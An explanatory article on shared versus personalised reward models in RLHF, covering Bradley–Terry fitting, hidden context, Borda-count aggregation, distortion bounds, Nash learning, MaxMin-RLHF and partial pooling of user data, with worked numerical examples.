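# Shared and personalised reward models in RLHF: whose preferences, and which contexts, one model can represent

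## What a reward model is and what counts as context

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it when people can recognise good behaviour, such as a clear explanation or a tactful refusal, but can't write down a rule for it. Researchers first applied RLHF to simulated robots and Atari games, then to language models, and it became widely known when ChatGPT was released in 2022. It is now one part of the training that follows a language model's initial training on text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it mainly with shaping the style of a model's answers and capturing preferences that are hard to quantify. Synthetic data has replaced much human-written material elsewhere in training, but according to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat human preference data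 as a competitive asset.

RLHF uses a reward model to score responses to prompts. The model is trained to predict which of two responses people choose. Most developers fit one reward model to the pooled choices of many people, and *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) still describes this as the norm. But people disagree, and the same person wants different things on different occasions. How much of that variety can one reward model represent, and when would a model fitted to a user, a group or a situation do better? The answer depends largely on what "one model" means, so this section begins with how reward models work.

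### RLHF in three steps

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple early example of a reward model. The goal was a language model that writes good short summaries of Reddit posts.

First they gathered summaries of each post from several sources, including the current model and the original poster, and asked paid labellers to pick the better of two. The released dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons. Most people can tell a good summary from a bad one faster than they can write a good one.

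The next step was to fit the reward model, a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number. Training adjusted the network so that the summary the labeller chose tended to get the higher number.

Finally, the language model wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the language model to produce high-scoring summaries more often. The team subtracted a penalty from the score whenever the language model drifted far from its starting point, partly because a reward model is unreliable on text unlike anything in its training data. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model about ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

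During that last step, the language model is trained on the score, with no new human judgments. If the score contains no information about who preferred what, the language model cannot recover it.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

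Here x is the prompt, A and B are two responses, and r is the score. The logistic function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Only differences between scores matter in this formula. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same amount to every response's score changes no prediction. A score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, but a gap of 1.5 between two responses means that people will choose the higher-scoring one about 82% of the time.

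The formula has no term for the person choosing or for the occasion. Liu and colleagues point out that this implies every annotator follows the same probability model, an assumption that *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) calls "preference uniformity". Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, keeps this assumption even though it adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons, without training a separate reward model. It still relies on an implicit difference in rewards, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that it inherits the same problem of whose preferences count.

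### Context and hidden context

Context here means anything that changes which response someone prefers: who the user is, the task, the audience, the setting or the criterion of judgement. Statisticians who write about RLHF sometimes use the word more narrowly, for the prompt itself. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) note that the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor, and the better answer to an etiquette question may depend on where that person lives. They also built a synthetic dataset of more than 20,000 items in which the preferred response flips when the context changes. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better essay has verified facts about nutrition and history under one criterion, and considers the effect on the food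 industry under another.

Some context reaches the reward model because the user types it into the prompt x. If a user writes "I'm a nurse, keep it short", the reward model can take both the user's job and the request for brevity into account, even if it receives no other context. Problems come from hidden context, which influenced people's choices but is not an input to the reward model.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced the idea to this literature and illustrates it with an imaginary chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Its developer asks customers which answers they find helpful. Most come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but the students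 who needed the money lose a great deal. Family income influenced the customers' choices, but the reward model's input included only the requests and responses.

The criterion of judgement can be hidden too. Anthropic's early public dataset contains one set of comparisons judged for helpfulness and another judged for harmlessness. A developer who merges the two sets without labelling the comparisons hides which criterion annotators used for each one.

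Ordinary data collection leaves out a lot of context. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, about 40 contractors compared responses to prompts that mostly came from OpenAI's customers. They had to guess what the customer wanted and could not see where a response would appear. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

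### Three reasons for disagreement

Two contractors disagreed in the remaining 27% of cases. There are at least three possible reasons, and we can't tell from the figure alone which apply.

Conflicting preferences may come from different people with different tastes. Suppose two friends ask a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One wants a long answer covering style, skin tone and budget, and the other wants two sentences. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a similar pair in a real dataset, with responses of 356 and 53 words. When they sorted disagreements by hand in two datasets, length played a part in 38% of them in one dataset and 44% in the other, and errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%.

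*One person in different situations* can produce the same pattern. On Monday, a teacher asks for an explanation of photosynthesis to refresh her own memory, and she wants a dense paragraph. On Tuesday she types the same words, but the explanation is for a class of nine-year-olds. Her prompt doesn't show which situation she is in, though sometimes a prompt does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people may prefer a cautious answer in safety-critical matters and dislike it in casual conversation, and the topic often shows which of these applies.

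Some labels also reflect *noise or carelessness*, as when a labeller near the end of a shift clicks on the left-hand answer without finishing reading the other. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

Annotators can also be inconsistent without being careless. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research to argue that people often answer without having any preference, or make one up on the spot from whatever is salient. It also raises a harder case, in which one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each is consistent, so repeating the questions would not expose the difference, and the two seem to have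 opposed tastes when they are actually answering different questions. A clearer instruction would fix this, while a separate reward model for each annotator would preserve the misunderstanding.

Siththaranjan and colleagues count noise as a form of hidden context, since an unseen random variable can represent it mathematically. This is reasonable for their theorems, but it helps to treat noise separately when designing a reward model, because it needs a different remedy. When judgements differ because the people or the situations differ, the model needs information about whichever one varies. Random errors don't require that information, and pooling many judgements is a sensible way to cancel them out.

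Pooled choices can look the same whether they reflect disagreement between people, differences between situations or unsteady judgement. If 60 of 100 recorded choices favour response A over response B, it could be that 60 people firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, that everyone prefers A in some situations and B in others and A's situations came up more often, or that everyone finds A slightly better but judges unsteadily. The Bradley–Terry model fits the same reward gap in each case, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. That gap is accurate for unsteady judges who share a mild preference, but it matches nobody's preference if people are split into two firmly opposed camps.

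To tell these cases apart, a developer must at least know which choices came from the same person, and should preferably have asked some questions twice. To save money, the InstructGPT team collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons. Tracking raters need not be intrusive. The method in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) requires only an anonymous number for each rater.

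### The possible designs

Developers can pass such information to the reward model in several ways, which are easiest to understand as functions with different inputs.

| Design | Input besides prompt x and response y | What can change the score of the same response to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| r(x,y) | nothing | nothing |
| r(x,y,g) | the user's group g | moving to another group |
| r(x,y,u) | the user u | a different user |
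| r(x,y,c) | a stated situation c | a different situation |
| r₁(x,y), r₂(x,y), … | nothing, but each user has a separate model | switching to another user's model |

The top row describes the shared reward model, which receives no information about the user and so gives a response the same score whoever is asking. The rows with u or with separate models describe personalised reward models.

A group g can be one people already recognise, or one an algorithm finds by clustering users who make similar choices, as in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024). The InstructGPT paper had already suggested models that developers could condition on the preferences of particular groups, and warned that someone would have to choose the groups. The input u may be an identifier, a description of the user or a record of past choices, and the named methods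 differ mostly in how they use it to compute a score. A stated situation c is often just extra text alongside the prompt. Commercial chatbots can already take it in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model before a conversation begins.

Separate reward models for each user are the hardest form of personalisation to get enough data for, though they seem the purest. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average user in PRISM, a widely used dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, contributed 5.7 conversations. That is too little data to train a good reward model from scratch.

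### Two meanings of "a single model"

Critics of RLHF often complain that it forces everyone into a single model. "A single model" can mean one set of parameters, in a network that a company trains and stores once, or one ranking of responses that applies to everybody. Whose preferences a single model can represent depends on which meaning is intended.

The number of networks can differ from the number of rankings they represent. The design r(x,y,u) takes the user u as an input, so one set of parameters can give users with different tastes different rankings. Conversely, a company could train ten networks on the same pooled data, average their scores and still have one ranking. A network that doesn't receive the user as an input must merge users' rankings into one. The complaint about silenced minorities is about this single ranking, however many networks produce it.

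Barreto and colleagues describe the merged case as equivalent to assuming a single user with the population's average preferences. Suppose that 51% of users prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other. A developer who must choose an answer before knowing who is asking can please at most 51% of users, but one who chooses afterwards can give everyone the answer they prefer. Barreto and colleagues show that, for any mix of preferences, choosing after the user is known does at least as well on average as choosing before.

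A user-aware reward model, r(x,y,u), can represent anything a shared one can by giving u no weight, so its best possible version is at least as good. It won't necessarily do better in practice, because finding that version may take more data and, when users agree, that version is no better than the best shared model.

Adding context to the input lets one network produce several rankings, but the network must also be trained to use that context well. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) investigates whether one network can infer a new person's reward function from a few of their choices placed in its input. *Using Context Is Not Enough* reports that reward models given past choices in this way do not use them effectively. Pitis and colleagues found that existing models benefited from stated context but sometimes did not fully account for it.

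### Merging two users

A small example shows what merging does. As in the models that Lee and colleagues and others use, each response has a few measurable qualities, and each user gives every quality a weight. The two qualities here are concise and formal. Response A is concise and informal, written (1, 0), and response B is long-winded and formal, written (0, 1). To get a user's score for a response, we multiply each quality by that user's weight for it and add the results.

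Priya's weights are (2, 0.5). She scores A at 2 and B at 0.5, so she prefers A by 1.5 points. Karl's weights are (0.5, 2), and he prefers B by 1.5 points. Both have clear preferences, and under the Bradley–Terry model each picks their favourite about 82% of the time.

Averaging the two users' weights gives (1.25, 1.25), so A and B both score 1.25. A shared reward model fitted to equal numbers of their choices also scores A and B equally, because A wins half of the pooled comparisons. These equal scores suggest indifference, though each user has a preference. A network that receives the user's identity avoids this problem, and needs only the same two qualities and a pair of weights for each user.

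Merging can also favour a compromise. Priya and Karl would each give 1.5 to a third response, C, that is fairly concise and fairly formal (0.6, 0.6). The averaged weights also give C 1.5, which is higher than their score for A or B. If the language model can produce only one answer for both users, C is a reasonable choice, because A or B would give one of them 2 and the other 0.5. A system that can tell the two users apart could give each of them 2, half a point more than C does.

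If the two groups are unequal in size, the tie disappears and the merged ranking favours one of them. Suppose there are three users like Priya for every one like Karl, and consider only A and B. A now wins about 66% of the pooled comparisons, and the shared model scores it 0.66 points above B for everyone, including Karl, who would pick B about four times in five. Averaging the weights would have given a gap of 0.75. The figures differ because fitting pools the probabilities of people's choices rather than the strengths of their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there are many responses to rank and the comparisons cover all pairs evenly, the shared model ranks them in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count.

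## What one reward model learns when people disagree

With only two responses, as in Priya and Karl's case, a shared reward model gives the higher score to whichever wins more of the pooled comparisons. With three, the model has three win rates to match, and when people disagree there may be no set of scores that matches them all. The Borda ranking that Siththaranjan and colleagues derived orders responses by the average share of comparisons each one wins against the others.

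A developer who fits a reward model to pooled choices is in effect applying a voting rule to them. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) find that training objectives across machine learning often amount to voting rules that nobody deliberately chose.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Besides even coverage of the pairs, the theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model free to give each response any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that also covers uneven sampling. At the best-fitting scores, a small change to any one response's score brings no improvement, so the derivative of the training loss with respect to that score is zero. For each response y, this condition works out as

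average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y chosen over z)

Here z is a response drawn at random from the pool that includes y, and a response ties with itself. The left-hand side is the win share that the fitted model predicts for y, and the right-hand side is y's Borda count. So the model gets every response's overall win share right, even if it gets particular match-ups wrong.

With the fitted scores held fixed, let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over z, which is the predicted win share of a response with score t. Since σ is increasing, f is too. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score, and vice versa.

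Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it. Those early versions assumed that one Bradley–Terry model had generated the choices. With hidden context, no such model exists, but the ranking result still holds.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options, which could be a chatbot's suggestions for dinner. The utilities below are theirs. The 10% of people who barely like pasta are among the 40% who can't stand curry.

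| Suggestion | Utility | Average utility | Share of comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for 40% | 6 | 60% | 1.03 |
| Pasta | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 65% | 1.17 |
| Toast | 2 for everyone | 2 | 25% | 0 |

Curry has more than twice the average utility of pasta, and 60% of people prefer it to both pasta and toast. The shared reward model still ranks pasta first, because pasta beats toast 90% of the time and curry does so only 60% of the time. The fitted scores imply that pasta beats curry in about 54% of comparisons, but the true figure is 40%.

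Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's Borda count equals its average percentile in people's personal rankings. A curry lover ranks curry first whether its utility is 10 or 3.1, so the size of its lead doesn't affect the count. Borda counts therefore give little weight to extreme likes and dislikes. That isn't always a fault, since a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

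Halpern and colleagues describe the result as favouring widely acceptable options over those with strong support. The classic complaint is that this rewards blandness. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, illustrate this with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of reader. One type strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Short and long summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, while medium ones have an average of 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against each of the other lengths, so they rank first.

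A response's Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the pool and how common they are. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two groups disagree about two responses and both find a third middling. Raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even though neither group's preferences change. Collecting more data would not remove this dependence, even with infinitely many comparisons.

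To see how often this might happen with real opinions, Halpern and colleagues estimated utilities from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136, so most rankings were stable. Language models may be more exposed to the problem than surveys because they tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues warn that such near-duplicates can change the learned scores even when people's preferences stay the same.

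Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. Under that rule, curry would come first.

### When the ranking matches average utility

Borda counts and average utility give the same ranking in one important case. A person's residual for a response is their utility for it minus the average across people. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if residuals are independent and have the same distribution for every response, then under a mild technical condition the shared model ranks responses by average utility.

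Ordinary judging error meets this condition if labellers' random errors are about the same size for every summary. The condition tends to fail when some responses are divisive and others are not, as with dinner, where opinions about curry vary widely but everyone agrees about toast.

No method can recover average utility from anonymous comparisons alone. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone. In one world, half of users value response B at 3 and the other half at −1, so B averages 1 and is the better choice. In another world, the two halves value B at 1 and −3, so B averages −1 and A is better. If people always choose what they prefer, they split evenly between A and B in both worlds. The data are identical, so any method must give the same answer in both worlds and be wrong in one of them.

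This version of the argument assumes that people choose without error, but Shirali and colleagues extended the impossibility to any continuous model of noisy choice, including Bradley–Terry. Numerical ratings would avoid it in principle, since least-squares regression on people's utilities converges to the average, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show. However, people would have to report their utilities on a common scale, which is hard to achieve with a rating form.

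### The college-aid example in numbers

The imaginary admissions chatbot from the previous section shows how much depends on noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that 80% of its users might be high-income but don't say how strong anyone's preferences are, so the strengths here are invented. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, high-income users prefer an answer without the Pell Grant information by 0.1, and low-income users prefer one with it by 1.0. Including the information then raises average utility by 0.2 × 1.0 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12.

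If everyone always chooses the answer they prefer, the answer with the information wins 20% of comparisons, so the shared reward model ranks it lower. If each user instead follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, they choose one answer over the other with probability σ(β × utility gap), where β measures how sharply choices follow preferences. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the answer they prefer.

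| Sharpness β | Low-income users choosing the aid information | High-income users choosing it | All comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 47.5% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 37.8% | 50.1% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 26.9% | 41.5% |
| no noise | 100% | 0% | 20% |

At β = 1 the shared model gets the order right. High-income users care so little that they choose almost at random, so their votes nearly cancel out, while low-income users choose the information much more often than not. At β = 10 even a slight preference produces a fairly reliable choice. Low-income users were already choosing the information close to 100% of the time, so their choices can't show that they care ten times as much. The ranking flips just above β = 5.

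Pooled comparisons reflect how strongly people prefer an option only because individual choices are noisy. When utility gaps are small, the logistic function σ is nearly linear, so the pooled win rate is roughly one half plus β/4 times the average utility gap. The approximation fails when some preferences are strong enough to reach the flat part of the curve.

More careful annotators could therefore make this reward model worse, but only if people choose less consistently when they care less, as Bradley–Terry assumes. If a labeller clicks at random whatever the question, the resulting errors carry no information about anyone's preferences.

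### Misreporting

Voting rules give voters reasons to vote strategically, and social choice theorists have long known that the Borda count is vulnerable to this. In the dinner example, a curry lover's honest ranking is curry, pasta, toast. Suppose a sixth of the curry lovers (a tenth of all annotators) claim to prefer toast to pasta. Pasta's win rate against toast falls from 90% to 80%, and its overall share falls from 65% to 60%, level with curry, so one more false answer would put curry first.

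That lie promotes the option with the highest average utility, but strategic voting could also promote a worse one. Its practical effect probably depends on who supplies the comparisons. A contractor who will never use the product has little to gain, but users who rely on the system their feedback trains, or an organised group of them, have more reason to vote strategically.

A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) identifies two such procedures, assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. The first holds a separate vote on each choice the system will face, counting only which side each person takes. The second, random dictatorship, picks one person by lot and follows that person's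 preferences.

Voting rules that ignore strength of preference can't reward exaggeration, but they also can't register that low-income students care more. On the Pell Grant question, a majority vote would go 80 to 20 against showing the information, and random dictatorship would show it with probability one in five. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a remedy by Kleine Buening and colleagues that works on the comparisons. It takes a median of separately fitted estimates, but is only approximately strategyproof.

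### Distortion

These examples show that a shared model can choose badly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how badly in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, using the idea of distortion from voting theory. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, in the worst case over possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that average utility could be as low as a third of the best achievable.

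Gölz and colleagues scale utilities from 0 to 1 and model each user's choices with a personal Bradley–Terry model with sharpness β. The shared reward model describes what they call a "mythical user", whose utilities best explain the data but may not belong to any real person. Distortion measures how much real users lose when a developer optimises for the mythical user.

Some loss is unavoidable. If each user supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee distortion below

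(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 1.08 at β = 1, 1.66 at β = 3 and 5 at β = 10, and it approaches β/2 as β grows. At β = 3, a person chooses their best possible response over their worst about 95% of the time.

The proof uses a population much like the chatbot's. A small minority gets utility 1 from one special response and nothing from the rest. The majority gets a tiny utility from every response except the special one. Gölz and colleagues balance the two groups so that every response beats every other exactly half the time. A method can then only guess which of the many responses is special, even though the special response's average utility is about β/2 times that of any other.

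The bound doesn't cover every method when each user gives two or more comparisons, because a method might then identify the minority from which choices go together. Gölz and colleagues extend the bound to that case only for methods that rarely pick a response that loses to every other one, a group that includes RLHF and most reasonable voting rules.

RLHF has higher distortion than the unavoidable minimum. If there is no limit on how far training can move the language model from its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at least about β and at most about β²/4 when β is large. In practice, developers penalise this movement, and Gölz and colleagues show that distortion can grow exponentially in β when the movement is limited.

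Their construction has three responses: a favourite, a fallback and a dud. Let β be 10. Nearly everyone values the favourite at 1, the fallback at 0.1 and the dud at 0, but two users in 10,000 value only the dud, at 1. Suppose also that the favourite appears in the data 30,000 times as often as either of the others, so almost every comparison includes it. The fallback beats the favourite about 2.2 times in 10,000. The dud beats it about 2.5 times in 10,000, because of the few users who value only the dud, so the reward model scores the dud above the fallback.

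That would do no harm if the language model could produce the favourite. But suppose it almost never did so before RLHF, and the limit on how far RLHF can move the model prevents it from starting. That leaves only the fallback and the dud. RLHF then trains the model to produce the dud, which has an average utility of 0.0002, instead of the fallback, whose average utility of 0.1 is 500 times higher.

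This example is contrived, so ordinary RLHF may not face the same risk. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparison data resemble the language model's own output. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, answers that question for RLHF with a cap on extreme scores. It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses in the data and the responses the model tends to produce. Distortion grows in proportion to β, the best possible rate, when there is no mismatch, and roughly as β times the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two distributions when there is one. The paper therefore calls the loss moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

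This considerably weakens the argument that disagreement alone makes RLHF fail. It also gives developers something practical to check, because comparison data often come from several sources, as they did for the Reddit summaries.

#### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, a different training method, achieves the unavoidable minimum exactly, with or without a limit on movement. It models how often people choose each response over each other one, rather than reducing the comparisons to one score per response. It then searches for a policy, meaning a possibly random way of choosing responses, that no permitted rival beats on average. The method gets its name because this policy is a Nash equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each pick a response and people's choices decide the winner.

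Gölz and colleagues' short proof starts from the fact that the game treats both players alike, so an equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any permitted rival. One such rival is the policy with the highest average utility, which exists even though nobody can identify it. Because σ is curved, a win rate of one half doesn't guarantee equal average utility, but it does limit how far apart the two averages can be, and that limit is the bound above. The corresponding argument for RLHF has to apply the limit twice, because the Borda winner is only guaranteed to do well against the pool of responses as a whole.

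For dinner, Nash learning would choose curry, which beats both alternatives. At β = 10, it would still hide the Pell Grant information, because with only two responses it picks the majority's choice, as RLHF does. If each user's less-preferred answer is worth 0, showing the information has an average utility of 0.2 and hiding it 0.08, so both methods fall short of the best average utility by a factor of 2.5. The guarantee limits this shortfall to a factor of 5.

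### Repairs that keep one model

Nash learning changes how a developer aggregates the comparisons. Other repairs try to detect the disagreement, or to change whom the final policy serves.

*Distributional preference learning*, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed alongside their theorem, replaces the single score with a spread of scores. In one version the network outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s for each response, and the probability that A beats B is

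Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that some people love and others hate should get a wide spread, however much data there is. To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues compute r², the share of the variation in utility that the model's inputs explain. A low r² suggests that hidden context is at work.

A 2023 test of this method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The lower r² for the mixture indicated that information was missing, although nobody had specified what. However, the mixture was partly artificial. In the original data, the prompts revealed the criterion, because most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel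 half of the data by the opposite criterion. The original mixture would probably have shown a smaller drop.

They also tried scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its spread of predicted scores, which penalises contested responses. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The more successful version of this method did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

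The same caution would hurt the chatbot's low-income users. Including the Pell Grant information scores a mean of 0.12 relative to leaving it out, with a standard deviation of 0.44, so a rule that judges responses by the low end of the spread would reject it. A wide spread shows that people disagree about a response, but not whether the response would endanger the people who object or only bore them mildly.

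*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) fits a separate reward model to each group of annotators, using data on who chose what. It then trains one policy to maximise the average reward of the worst-off group. This protects minorities from being outvoted, but it needs either known groups or an algorithm that can find them.

MaxMin also needs rewards that are comparable between groups. Comparisons determine only the gaps between a group's scores, but adding a constant to all of that group's scores can change which group counts as worst off. If each user's less-preferred answer again scores 0, high-income users can never get more than 0.1. If we ignore the penalty for movement, MaxMin then shows the Pell Grant information in about 9% of conversations, which gives both groups 0.09. Adding one point to both of the high-income users' scores doesn't change their choices, but it makes low-income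 users the worst-off group, so MaxMin shows the information every time.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards give the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the data. The natural choice is the plain average across users. The result rules out MaxMin and Nash social welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together. A developer can still defend MaxMin as fair, but has to judge who is badly off, which the comparisons can't establish. As a compromise, Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximising average utility while limiting the harm to any person or group.

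Another difficulty is that small groups supply few comparisons. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF served a minority worse as its share of the data shrank. They keep the MaxMin objective but learn one set of reward features from all groups' data, and fit only the weights on those features separately for each group.

The SharedRep-RLHF experiments used simulated groups. In a film-review task, the majority wanted concise text and the minority wanted text that was also positive. With a minority of 1%, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's average score from 0.59 to 0.69, while a policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.81. On school mathematics problems, the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted step-by-step questioning. SharedRep-RLHF scored higher than plain MaxMin-RLHF with minorities of up to 10% (0.29 against 0.19 at 10%),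 but slightly lower at 15% and 20%. Sharing features seems to help most when a group has too little data of its own, but it does not solve the problem of comparing groups.

#### Aiming for the average

If the average across users is the right target, anonymous comparisons aren't enough to reach it. Shirali and colleagues show that pairs of comparisons by the same person help. From these pairs, a developer can estimate how much the utility gap between two responses varies from user to user, then use that variance to correct the pooled win rate. This moves the fitted ranking closer to the average without identifying anyone.

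Keeping only the comparisons on which everyone agrees recovers the average exactly, provided that every type of user labels every comparison. With panels of four high-income users and one low-income user, and β = 10, the pooled data favour hiding the Pell Grant information. But when a panel is unanimous, the odds that it chose to show the information are e^(10 × (1.0 − 4 × 0.1)) = e⁶, or about 400 to 1. This is because high-income users sometimes choose the information by chance, whereas the low-income user almost never rejects it.

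However, only about one panel in 190 would be unanimous, so almost all comparisons would be discarded. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, any method that trains the language model directly on comparisons must discard every one on which people disagree if it is to reliably find the best policy. In a test with three simulated types of user who disagreed about length, training on unanimous labels raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%.

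A practical alternative is to fit a personalised reward model for each type, average their scores, and use the averages to relabel the data for training a single policy. So even a developer who wants one policy for everyone may need personalised reward models.

All these repairs give every user the same policy. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, instead condition a single policy on the user's groups. Groups may overlap, so a user can be both a student and a nurse. Their method extends Nash learning so that, given enough data, the bound of about β/2 holds within every group at once, measured against the best fixed policy for that group. It needs only one comparison per user, and the amount of data it needs grows slowly with the number of groups, though the sample must still include enough members of each small group.

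The bound also improves when group membership helps predict what people want. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the policy is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without group information. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, the worst-case bound is the same as before.

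## When data from other users helps and when it misleads

To predict what Karl will like, a developer can use Karl's own choices, everyone else's, or both. Karl's choices reflect his tastes, but he may have made only a handful, so an estimate based on them alone may be noisy. Other users have together made thousands of choices, which averages out the noise, but those choices reflect other people's tastes. The best mix depends on how noisy the choices are, how much users differ and how many choices Karl has made.

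### Separate, pooled and partially pooled estimates

Suppose a reward model needs one number for each user, such as how much that user values concise answers. These numbers have variance τ² across users. Each user supplies n comparisons, and each comparison measures that user's number with noise variance σ². The error of an estimate is its expected squared distance from the user's true number.

A separate estimate averages Karl's n readings and ignores everyone else. Averaging divides the noise variance by n, so the error is σ²/n.

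A fully pooled estimate averages everyone's readings and applies the result to every user, as a shared reward model does. With many users, the noise almost cancels out. But Karl still differs from the average user by an amount whose expected square is τ², and more data from other people can't reduce that difference.

The two errors are equal when the number of comparisons per user is n = σ²/τ². The pooled estimate is better when users have fewer comparisons than this, and the separate estimate is better when they have more.

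Partial pooling gives Karl's own average a weight w and the average across users the remaining 1 − w. The error is then

w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ²

which is smallest when

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Karl's own data therefore count for more when he has made more choices or when users differ widely. The table uses σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.05, which puts the crossover at 20 comparisons.

| Comparisons per user, n | Weight on the user's own data | Separate error | Pooled error | Partially pooled error |
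|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.000 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.008 |

Partial pooling has the lowest error in every row. It helps most at the crossover, where it halves the error.

In *Model-sharing Games*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2020) derive exact versions of these formulas for a finite number of participants. Their example is hospitals deciding whether to combine their statistical models of how well a procedure works, but the same mathematics applies here. With M users, the pooled error is σ²/(Mn) + τ²(M − 1)/M, and the crossover is still at n = σ²/τ², whatever M is. Once each user has passed the crossover, adding more users therefore can't make a fully pooled model more accurate than separate models. With the best weight, however, partial pooling always has a lower average error than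 no pooling.

Donahue and Kleinberg note that someone whose true value lies far from everyone else's can do much worse than the average error suggests. With the numbers above and ten comparisons each, a user two standard deviations from the mean gets an error of 0.10 from partial pooling, the same as from a separate estimate. At three standard deviations, the error from partial pooling is 0.21, about twice that of a separate estimate. If tastes follow a bell curve, about one user in 20 is more than two standard deviations from the mean, and using other people's data makes the estimates for those users less accurate.

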